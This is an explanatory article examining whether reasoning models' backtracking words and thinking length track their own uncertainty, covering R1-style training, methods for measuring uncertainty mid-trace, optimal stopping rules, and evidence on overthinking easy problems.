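# Whether reasoning models' backtracking and thinking length respond to their own uncertainty

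## What it means for a model's thinking to respond to its own uncertainty

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. The working, usually called the trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Much of it looks like a person thinking aloud. The model proposes an answer, writes "wait", checks a step, tries another method, and often returns to its first answer.

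A model that writes "wait" in its reasoning may be uncertain. It could also write "wait" because the problem resembles others that had long solutions, or because training made the word likely there, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. The difference matters to anyone who reads a long trace as a warning about the answer, and to anyone who pays for the tokens. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the network itself, so researchers can read the whole trace and the values the network computes as it writes.

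### How training produces long traces

Before reasoning models, users got step-by-step working with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) define reasoning models as those that write out their working unprompted. They find no obvious difference in structure between these models and ordinary chat models, so the behaviour must come from training.

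The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and gave it questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple program gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the working between two markers. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with its group:

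$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose, for example, that all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer. Then $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. This procedure is reinforcement learning on final answers. The reward does not depend on what the trace contains or on its length, apart from a cap of 32,768 tokens that the developers later doubled, so a correct answer gets the same reward after 900 tokens as after 9,000.

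The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and its average response grew steadily longer. The developers also counted ten "reflective" words, among them "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their count rose to five to seven times its starting level, though some of that rise may simply reflect longer responses. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after step 8,000 of 10,400, which Guo and colleagues present as an "aha moment". But they doubled the length cap at about step 8,200, when response length and accuracy both jumped, so the extra room may partly explain the surge. By contrast, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes runs of such training in which outputs first shrink and then lengthen.

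The released model, DeepSeek-R1, had a second source of hesitation. Before its reinforcement learning, the developers prepared thousands of example traces. They kept correct, readable attempts by R1-Zero, had annotators rewrite some in a conversational first-person style, and prompted another model to rewrite the rest in the same style, with a preference for working that included reflection and verification. They write that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The company then trained smaller "distilled" models, which many experiments on backtracking use, to imitate some 800,000 samples. These models therefore initially learned to write "wait" by copying it from those samples.

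### What backtracking looks like

Backtracking is a step in a trace that retracts, doubts or redoes earlier work. Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. An invented trace might run:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 33 + 20 = 53. Wait, 15 and 30 are on both lists, so I counted them twice. The multiples of 15 are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, which makes six. So the answer is 53 − 6 = 47. Hmm, let me test the method on 1 to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 is seven, and 5 + 3 − 1 is seven. Good, so it's 47. But does the range include 100? Yes, and I already counted it. The answer is 47.

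A reasoning model can write "wait" and then correct a real mistake, write "hmm" and then make a reasonable check that changes nothing, or write "but" and then reopen a point that was never in doubt. These three cases look much alike in the text.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, mark the places where a model might have stopped. They call a sentence an answer proposal if it contains an answer value and the model could plausibly commit to that answer and finish within a couple of sentences. The invented trace has four proposals and two distinct answers, but in three open models of 32 billion parameters each, tested on five mathematics and science benchmarks, 84 to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, proposed about five to nine times on average. A hesitation word ("wait", "but",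 "hmm") came straight after at least half of the mid-trace proposals and about 2% of the final ones. The 2% figure is low partly by definition, since a proposal counts as final only if the model proposes no answer after it.

### Uncertainty, difficulty and words of doubt

A model's uncertainty at a given point in its trace is how widely its probability would be spread across possible answers if it had to answer immediately. Researchers estimate it from those probabilities or by asking the model to state its confidence. Uncertainty in this sense need not involve feelings. It can change during the trace: in the invented example, the model would probably favor 53 strongly for one sentence, then switch to 47.

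Difficulty is a property of the problem and has to be measured independently of the model, for example by the share of people who solve the problem or the number of steps a known algorithm takes. Human ratings of difficulty don't fit models perfectly. On the MATH benchmark, which has five difficulty levels, Guo and colleagues found that R1-Zero sometimes did slightly better on middling levels than on the easiest. They attribute this mostly to the small number of level-1 problems (43 out of 500) and an uneven mix of topics, but they also warn that the levels reflect what people find hard.

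*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) treats "uncertainty estimation", where the model states how sure it is, and backtracking as separate behaviours. On 100 tasks, five distilled reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, against 14.4 for five ordinary models, and a larger share of those sentences showed each behaviour. These results describe only what the models write, and two models could be equally unsure of their answers and still differ this much in how often they mention it.

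How unsure a model is does not always match the difficulty of the problem, the correctness of its answer or the hesitation in its writing. A model can be sure of a wrong answer to an easy question, or have memorised the answer to an olympiad problem and still write "hmm" before giving it. Over a mixed set of problems, though, uncertainty and trace length tend to rise together, because hard problems tend to leave models unsure and to have long solutions. A correlation between the two across a whole benchmark is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty makes the model think longer.

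### Three explanations of a long, hesitant trace

The simplest explanation for why a model keeps checking its answer is that it is unsure. Cheng and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the model internally represents its confidence, that checking raises this confidence, and that the model commits to an answer once its confidence is high enough. They find that most traces contain a single answer, but this does not refute the hypothesis, since a model can doubt a right answer and check it repeatedly. Reinforcement learning could produce such a mechanism, because checking an attempt that is probably wrong sometimes corrects it, and corrected attempts earn reward.

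In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue that because the reward depends only on the final answer, there is little reason to expect the length of the working to adapt to the problem. This seems too strong, because rewarding an outcome also shapes whatever leads to it, and checking a doubtful result leads to more right answers. But the reward gives the model no reason to stop checking a result that is already reliable.

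An experiment by Palod and colleagues supports a different account, in which the model reacts to how the problem looks. They trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid by writing out the steps of a search algorithm called A\*, whose exact number of operations measures a maze's difficulty. On mazes from the same generator as the training set, the length of the model's working roughly tracked the number of operations. On some other kinds of maze, the two were unrelated. Grids with no walls should have been trivial, yet the model solved only 5 out of 100, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit. The researchers conclude that length tracked similarity to the training data. The model had 380 million parameters and learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how much it happens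 in large models.

There are hints that training can tie a model's thinking to features of a question rather than to the model's own uncertainty. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines distilled models whose training data mixed solutions with and without backtracking. The style a model used correlated with irrelevant features of the wording, and opening the trace with "Let" or "To" could change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. DeepSeek's own data could have a similar effect. Its mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens and its general ones about 1,400, and the developers added deliberately brief traces for sums such as 1 plus 2. A model could learn from this to write at length when a question resembles a competition problem, regardless of its own chance of solving it.

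The remaining possibility is that reflection is a habit. Training may have made "wait" a likely word after an answer proposal, on easy and hard problems alike, because attempts that contained it were rewarded and using it was not penalized. Hu and colleagues report work in which reflection was largely confirmatory and rarely changed the final answer, as we would expect of a habit. But they also report evidence that these models contain information about whether an answer is correct, and that this information is closely related to when they reflect. The internal patterns that drive backtracking also seem to exist already in base models, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models when to use them. The dispute is then about what cues models to backtrack.

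Nothing forces a single cue on a whole trace. In the invented example the "wait" fits doubt and the "but" fits habit.

### Four tests

1. Thinking should vary with the model's own uncertainty. The fair comparison is between several attempts at the same problem, where difficulty is constant: attempts in which the model is less sure should run longer. Across different problems, a model that reacts only to appearances could pass as well.
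2. Backtracking should come where the uncertainty is. Within one trace, hesitation should follow a shaky intermediate answer more often than a firm one. A pure habit predicts the same rate after both.
3. Changing the uncertainty should change the thinking. Researchers can push a model's confidence up or down, for instance by adding a vector to its internal numbers, and see whether the trace shortens or lengthens. This is the only test of the four that can show cause. It has its own trap, which is that the push may act on the word "wait" directly and bypass confidence altogether.
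4. Thinking should stop once the uncertainty is resolved. If the answer has settled and the model's probability stays on it, another thousand tokens of checking count against the model, however well it does elsewhere.

Mixed results are likely. If a reward for correct answers with no penalty for length made models sensitive to their own uncertainty at all, they would think longer when unsure but also keep thinking when sure.

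### The standard: when to stop

To say that a model thinks too long or too little, one needs a rule for the right amount. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, call this a metareasoning problem: the decision is about whether more reasoning is worth having. They set the value of stopping at a given point as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus a price $\lambda$ for every token spent. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, read $\lambda$ as the gain in confidence that justifies paying for one more token. In slightly simplified notation, their rule is

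$$V_i = \max\{\,p_i,\;\; \mathbb{E}[V_{i+1}] - \lambda\,(L_{i+1}-L_i)\,\}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that an answer given now would be correct, $L_i$ is the number of tokens so far, and $V_i$ is the value of the position under the best decisions from there on. The model should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. In words: continue while the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the tokens it costs.

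Ehab and colleagues trained stopping policies with several per-token penalties, including $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. At that value, the penalty for a block of 1,000 tokens is 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy. The probabilities below are invented, and we assume for now that nothing after the next block would help.

| State of the model | Chance correct now | After 1,000 more tokens | Gain | Cost | Decision |
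|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.005 | 0.02 | stop |
| Doubtful, with a useful check to run | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | continue |
| Doubtful and stuck | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 | stop |

The confident and checkable states behave as expected. The stuck state is included because, as Ni and colleagues stress, uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether the model should continue, since the same uncertainty can come just before a better answer or at a dead end. If the stuck model could reach 0.45 after 5,000 tokens, the gain of 0.25 would exceed the token penalty of 0.10, so it should continue even though the next block alone is a net loss. The formula therefore uses $V_{i+1}$, which accounts for the whole future, instead of $p_{i+1}$.

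Many practical methods use a cruder rule and stop once confidence passes a fixed level. No fixed level gives the right decisions in the table, because a rule that stops at 0.20 must also stop at 0.55. More generally, Ehab and colleagues prove that for any price between 0 and 1, there are stopping problems in which the best fixed level does worse than the optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even with perfect knowledge of the chance of being correct. This is a worst-case result and does not give the size of the loss on ordinary problems.

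The rule changes how to read the four tests. An unsure model may be right to give up early on a hopeless problem, so "longer when less sure" is only a rough expectation. DeepSeek's training reward in effect sets $\lambda = 0$, which puts no penalty on thinking longer, so the only reason to stop is that further thinking might overturn a correct answer.

### AUROC and probes

Experiments in this field often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a score meant to track correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking. If every correct attempt scored 0.99 and every incorrect one scored 0.98, the AUROC would be perfect, but the scores would be terrible as statements of confidence.

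A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token. The probe learns to predict, for example, whether an answer given now would be correct. Training it doesn't change the model. If the probe predicts well, the hidden states contain that information, but researchers need another experiment to find out whether the model uses it when it writes the next "wait".

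## Measuring a model's uncertainty while it thinks

In the middle of a trace, a model outputs probabilities only for the next token. To find out how unsure it is about the answer, researchers have to make it answer at that point, ask it how confident it is, run it again, or read its hidden states.

Researchers usually judge a measure of a model's uncertainty by its AUROC against correctness, because nobody has a record of how unsure the model was. This test is imperfect because a measure's AUROC falls when it accurately shows that the model was sure of a wrong answer.

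### Forcing an answer

The most direct method is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, do this at hesitation words. When the model writes "Wait", their program replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer and records the probability of each token in the trial answer. If the confidence is too low to stop, the program deletes the trial answer and the model carries on from where it was. They compute answer confidence as a geometric mean:

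$$C = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the trial answer and $p_t$ is the highest probability the model gives to any token at position $t$. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684 and its cube root is about 0.88. The product is the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as answers get longer, so taking the root makes long and short answers comparable.

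But taking the root can also hide doubt. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the other nine a probability of 1. The confidence is then 0.93, although the model was unsure of the only token that mattered. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary average instead, which can hide even more doubt. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1, it gives 0.69, while the geometric mean gives 0.46. Confidence can also come out too low, as when a model is sure of the value but hesitates between writing "1/2" and "0.5".

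This method needs token probabilities and a way to insert text into the trace, so it mostly suits open-weight models. Its main weakness is that after a long trace, the probabilities of the answer tokens saturate near 1, whether or not the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to avoid this by cutting traces at 95% of their length and forcing an answer there. On a set of hard graduate-level questions, this was too early for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which often hadn't chosen an option yet, and the AUROC was about 0.52. After the full trace, the AUROC was still only 0.58, and most of the probabilities had saturated.

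Kumaran also rescales the probabilities with a temperature $T$, which he fits on separate questions so that average confidence matches accuracy:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of option $i$. With $T = 2$, a probability of 0.97 against three rivals at 0.01 becomes about 0.77. This corrects the general level of confidence, but adds little information about which answers are wrong.

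*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) compares two rules for deciding when a model from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, has thought enough. One relies only on the model's confidence in a trial answer, and the other checks whether the model ends its own thinking after giving that answer. On 500 mathematics problems, the confidence rule led to lower accuracy.

### Entropy over the possible answers

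Answer confidence looks only at the likeliest answer. Entropy takes in all of them:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of the model's answer distribution is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability, and for four options it reaches a maximum of 2 bits when they are equally likely.

| Probabilities of options A, B, C, D | Highest probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
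| 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The two middle rows have the same answer confidence, but in one the model has narrowed the question to two options and in the other it has ruled nothing out.

Computing entropy requires the same access as answer confidence, plus a list of possible answers, which most mathematics problems lack. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a common workaround in which the model is forced to answer and the entropy of its predictions is averaged over the answer's tokens. This brings back the problems of length and spelling. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the model favors, so in the divisibility example from the previous section, it would be low both before and after the model switches from 53 to 47.

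### Asking the model

Reported confidence is the cheapest measure. Cheng and colleagues append an unfinished sentence after each answer proposal, in which the model is about to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and read the probabilities of the ten digits. The score is the expected value:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot p(d)$$

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the expected score is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. If the probabilities of 7 and 9 are swapped, it is 7.9. The most likely digit is 8 both times, so the expected score reflects differences that the printed number doesn't. Without token probabilities, researchers have only the printed number.

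What a model's confidence measures also depends on when researchers ask for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence given before thinking estimates whether the model can solve the question, while confidence given after answering estimates whether that particular answer is right. Only the later estimate can reflect what happened in the trace.

A model's reported confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often its answers are correct, so that about 90 of every 100 answers rated 90% are right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds the same for benchmarks that demand a lot of reasoning, but on factual questions the advantage is less consistent, and small models trained by imitating longer traces were often worse calibrated than ordinary chat models. *Reasoning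 about Uncertainty* (2025) finds that reasoning models are typically overconfident, often reporting more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning makes this worse. These findings are compatible because a model can be better calibrated than its predecessors and still be overconfident. Asking models to reconsider their own traces improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

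*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that the overconfidence arises because longer reasoning makes a trace more consistent with itself, which raises the confidence the model reports. If that is right, comparisons of reported confidence with trace length are hard to interpret, because the length may be changing the confidence.

Training can improve the confidence numbers a model reports. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) hypothesizes that a model's hidden states already contain a weak confidence signal that its reported number expresses badly, and finds that calibration training makes this signal cleaner in the late layers. Reinforcement learning alone may work poorly, because it can only reward confidence values that the model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first fine-tunes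 the model on examples to change which values it tends to give.

### Confidence or readiness to commit?

Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, questions whether a model's reported confidence is really an estimate of correctness. He gave four reasoning models questions from four benchmarks, from short factual questions to very hard open-ended ones. Each model answered, then rated its answer in a separate call on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third call, it chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. The rating prompt did not mention this choice.

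He then compared how well the rating predicted the two outcomes:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. For answer-token probabilities, which were available for seven combinations, the median was −0.03.

A positive gap can arise even if a model's confidence is only an estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff, its confidence will predict abstention better than correctness. Kumaran tested this explanation on four models answering without a reasoning trace. He removed the part of reported confidence that token probabilities could account for, and the rest still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This is good evidence that reported confidence reflects something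 besides the chance of being right.

The case is weaker for reasoning models. Their token probabilities contain little information about correctness, so removing what they explain removes little. The rating and the choice are also similar, since both calls show the model the same answer and trace and ask for a judgment. In all 16 combinations, the models abstained more often when they were wrong, by 5 to 26 percentage points, so their readiness to commit is related to correctness.

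Still, the finding matters for whether uncertainty makes a model think longer. If a model had a general readiness to commit that both raised its reported confidence and made it stop sooner, higher reported confidence would go with shorter traces even if the model's uncertainty about the answer affected neither.

Cheng and colleagues measured commitment differently, by whether the model stops thinking after it proposes an answer. The rank correlation between reported confidence and stopping was only 0.15 overall and 0.22 within traces, though even a perfect measure would have scored below 0.6 because so few proposals are final. Reported confidence may therefore predict what a model chooses when asked to choose, but still be a poor guide to when it stops checking.

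### Running the model again

Another approach is to let the model finish several times and count the answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, define agreement as the share of $K$ runs that give the most common answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where $a_i$ is the answer of run $i$ and $\hat{a}$ is the most common one. If six of eight runs end at 47 and two at 53, agreement is 0.75.

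Runs that start from the question measure uncertainty about the question as a whole. To measure uncertainty partway through a trace, researchers keep the trace up to that point and resample only the continuation. This can give a very different result from a forced answer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Just after the model in the divisibility example writes 53, a forced answer would probably be 53 with high confidence, while in most continuations the model would catch the double counting and end at 47.

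Resampling takes a lot of compute because each run may use thousands of tokens. Its estimates are coarse when there are few runs, since two runs can only give a score of 0.5 or 1. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

Del and colleagues tested agreement between runs and reported confidence on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. When they used several runs, they averaged the confidence reported by the runs that gave the most common answer. They also averaged the two measures into a combined score. If two runs agree and report 90% and 80%, for example, agreement is 1, reported confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. The table gives average AUROCs.

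| Measure | Runs | Mathematics | Science and other technical subjects | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Reported confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

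Combining both measures over two runs gave a higher AUROC than using either one over eight runs. The weighting hardly mattered, as long as both measures had some weight. Combining them helped most where they were least correlated, in mathematics and with few runs, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But these AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so part of each score may come from recognizing hard questions. Comparing answers to the same question could give lower scores.

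In the same experiments, Del and colleagues had a model read each finished trace and rate the answer by the hedging and expressions of certainty it found. This was the weakest of six methods in all three groups of subjects. In mathematics, it reached an AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.732 for asking for a confidence number.

### Probes and next-token entropy

A probe turns hidden states into a probability. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

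$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A total of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82. To train the probe, researchers make the model answer at many points in many reasoning traces and mark each answer right or wrong. They need access to the model's internals and an answer key.

The meaning of a probe's probability depends on the labels used to train it. Kumaran trained two probes on the same hidden states of Gemma 4, an open Google model, which answered without a reasoning trace. The probe that predicted whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of about 0.66, and the probe that predicted whether the model would later abstain reached about 0.94. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the hidden states. A probe can also learn to recognize hard problems instead of the model's uncertainty, a risk that a later section examines.

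Next-token entropy is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at each step. Computing it requires the full distribution but doesn't require interrupting the model's thinking. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, compare it with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. If $p$ is 0.9, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 regardless of how the remaining probability is distributed, but the entropy is 0.47 bits if it all falls on one other token and 1.47 bits if it is spread evenly over a thousand.

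Both quantities measure uncertainty about the next word, which can have little to do with uncertainty about the answer. Entropy is high where "so", "thus" and "therefore" would all fit, and low where the model copies a number it got wrong earlier. So Grünefeld and colleagues also measure uncertainty about the eventual answer at every step, but this requires a second pass through the model and works only after the trace has ended, when researchers know the model's answer.

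They summarized each trace by 30 features, such as the average uncertainty early and late and how steeply it fell, and trained a classifier to predict correctness. The best AUROC was 0.807. For the two reasoning models in the test, both very small, the AUROC was 0.73 and 0.79 on school mathematics and about 0.66 on logic puzzles. The pattern of uncertainty over a whole trace is therefore somewhat predictive of correctness. The uncertainty at a single sentence may not be, since Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship when they measured the entropy of answer proposals.

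### When two measures come apart

Li and colleagues compared answer confidence with a measure from inside the network. When a model processes a token, each of its "attention heads" distributes weights that sum to 1 over the tokens so far. The entropy of those weights, relative to its maximum, is

$$H_{\text{att}} = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \log a_j}{\log k}$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $k$ is the number of tokens. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 over four tokens give 0.68. The researchers add this up over a window of recent tokens and all the heads in the last four layers, and then compute the percentage change since the first "wait". They treat a drop of more than 10% as a sign that the reasoning has converged.

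On Qwen3-8B, the correlation between answer confidence and this change was −0.71 for problems from AMC 2023, an American mathematics contest, and −0.38 for the harder AIME 2024. The correlation should be negative, because confidence is expected to rise as attention narrows. Li and colleagues interpret the weaker correlation as a sign that the two measures become less closely related as problems get harder, and that high confidence with diffuse attention is superficial.

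That is possible, but the evidence is limited. The two contests have 40 and 30 problems, the analysis covers one model, and each trace contributes many measurements. The AIME traces were also about 50% longer on average, so the change since the first "wait" covers a longer stretch of text. The researchers' main evidence that falling attention entropy marks a reliable answer comes from the 274 of 500 traces that ended correctly. They left out the traces that ended wrongly, where attention might narrow just as much. The comparison does show that thresholds on the two measures can give different verdicts, particularly on the problems where the verdict matters most.

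### When the provider hides the trace

Many commercial providers hide both their models' traces and their hidden states. This rules out probes, attention entropy, next-token entropy within the trace and forced answers at a chosen point. Any token probabilities they offer for the final answer come only after the thinking ends, when saturation is worst.

When the reasoning trace is hidden, researchers can still use reported confidence and agreement between complete runs, since both need only the model's visible output. But these measures apply to the question or the finished answer, and can't show how uncertainty changed during the thinking. If the provider also drops the hidden trace from the conversation, a model asked about its confidence in a follow-up question must rate its answer without the reasoning that led to it, so it is safer to request the confidence rating in the same response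 as the answer. Providers often reveal how many tokens the thinking took, but using that count to measure uncertainty would assume that thinking length responds to uncertainty, which is the question under study.

### Choosing two measures

Two measures of uncertainty are useful together if they fail for different reasons. Answer confidence and entropy from the same forced answer are a poor pair because both are computed from the same probabilities and saturate together.

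With an open-weight model, a reasonable pair of measures is the entropy of a forced answer and the model's reported confidence, both taken at the same point in the trace. Entropy is closest to the definition of uncertainty used here but saturates late in the trace, and reported confidence may reflect readiness to commit. Where the two disagree, it is worth resampling about eight continuations from that point. When the trace is hidden, the best available pair is reported confidence and agreement across at least two runs.

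The two measures also help to interpret a link with thinking length. If traces run longer when both measures show doubt, the model's uncertainty about the answer is a plausible cause. If length varies only with reported confidence, the cause is more likely the model's readiness to commit to an answer, or the long trace may itself have changed the reported confidence.

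## Overthinking easy problems and underthinking hard ones

The simplest way to check how a reasoning model allocates its thinking is to give it problems of graded difficulty and plot the number of tokens in each trace against difficulty. This requires no measure of uncertainty. If models think longer when a problem demands it, length should rise with difficulty. Published results depart from this pattern on both easy and hard problems. Models write hundreds or thousands of tokens about questions they could answer at once, which researchers call overthinking. On hard problems, they sometimes drop good ideas before working them out, which one group calls underthinking.

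### Three ways to rate difficulty

The plot depends on how researchers rate the problems' difficulty. They usually use human ratings, such as the five levels of MATH or the school grades in ASDIV, a collection of word problems. These ratings don't depend on any model's behaviour but, as noted in the first section, they don't always match how hard the problems are for models.

For puzzles with a known algorithm, researchers can count exactly how many steps the algorithm needs, but the model may solve the puzzle some other way. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the search algorithm A\* performs 25 operations to find a route across an open grid from cell (18, 11) to cell (15, 12), although subtracting the coordinates shows at once that the goal is three steps one way and one step the other.

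The third option is to rate a problem's difficulty by the model's own performance, such as the share of its attempts that are wrong or the amount of thinking it needs before it can answer. This measures how hard the problem is for that particular model, but the rating isn't independent of the trace. If a model abandons right answers because it thinks too long, its failure rate rises, the problem counts as hard, and the long traces then look appropriate.

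### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) popularized the term "overthinking". When several models were asked for the answer to 2 plus 3, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than ordinary models, or about 20 times as many. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 "solutions", meaning stretches of text that each state an answer. The first took 39 tokens. The model then counted imaginary objects, checked the sum by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and discussed whether modular arithmetic would change the result.

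To measure this, Chen and colleagues defined the outcome efficiency of a response:

$$e = c \cdot \frac{f}{L}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens and $f$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor $c$ is 1 if a correct answer appears anywhere in the response and 0 if not. The efficiency on a benchmark is the average over all its problems. For the sum 2 + 3, the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. An ordinary model that gives one solution and stops has an efficiency equal to its accuracy.

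| Model | Accuracy, school problems (ASDIV) | Tokens | Efficiency | Accuracy, competition problems (MATH) | Tokens | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (ordinary) | 95.6% | 166 | 95.6% | 75.4% | 553 | 75.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 742 | 41.9% | 93.0% | 2,408 | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 845 | 45.9% | 96.4% | 2,704 | 51.0% |

On the school problems, the reasoning models used four to five times as many tokens as Llama for about one more point of accuracy. When they found the right answer, their first solution contained it more than 92% of the time. Later solutions tended to repeat earlier methods. For example, a second model sorted the 13 solutions for 2 + 3 into seven strategies.

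The measure treats every check of a correct answer as waste, but a model can't know in advance which of its answers are correct. Suppose each token carries a penalty of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the value from Ehab and colleagues in the first section. A 300-token check then carries a penalty of 0.006, so it is worth making if it corrects more than 0.6% of answers. In up to 8% of the successful cases, a later solution supplied the first correct answer. One check could therefore easily be worthwhile, although checking 2 + 3 twelve times could not.

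Within MATH, responses used more tokens as difficulty rose but contained fewer solutions. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 on levels 4 and 5, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 4.6 to 3.9. If doubt made the models re-solve problems, they should have done so more often on hard ones. The definition of a solution may explain part of the drop, because a struggling model can change its approach several times before it states any answer, and those changes don't count as solutions.

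### Newer evidence on easy questions

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on questions that a bright middle-school student could solve, including sums, date arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a trace, so the researchers could compare the two modes in the same model. They report that thinking took five to twenty times as long on simple questions, with little or no gain in accuracy. But on simple reasoning tasks, thinking helped models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The same question can therefore be easy for a large model and hard for a small one, so a single human rating of its difficulty can't be right for both.

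To see what the extra text did, Zhang and colleagues had another model split the traces of four large models into steps that each reach an answer. The three smaller models tended to approach the right answer gradually and then check it repeatedly. The largest, Qwen3-235B, moved among several answers, and the right one could appear at any point and then be dropped. On one set of date problems, Qwen3-235B scored 52.9% with its full traces and 63.3% when the researchers cut them after the eighth step.

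However, some checks that look redundant in a trace evidently prevent errors. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after two consecutive checks of the same answer, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Allowing a third check raised it to 80.2%.

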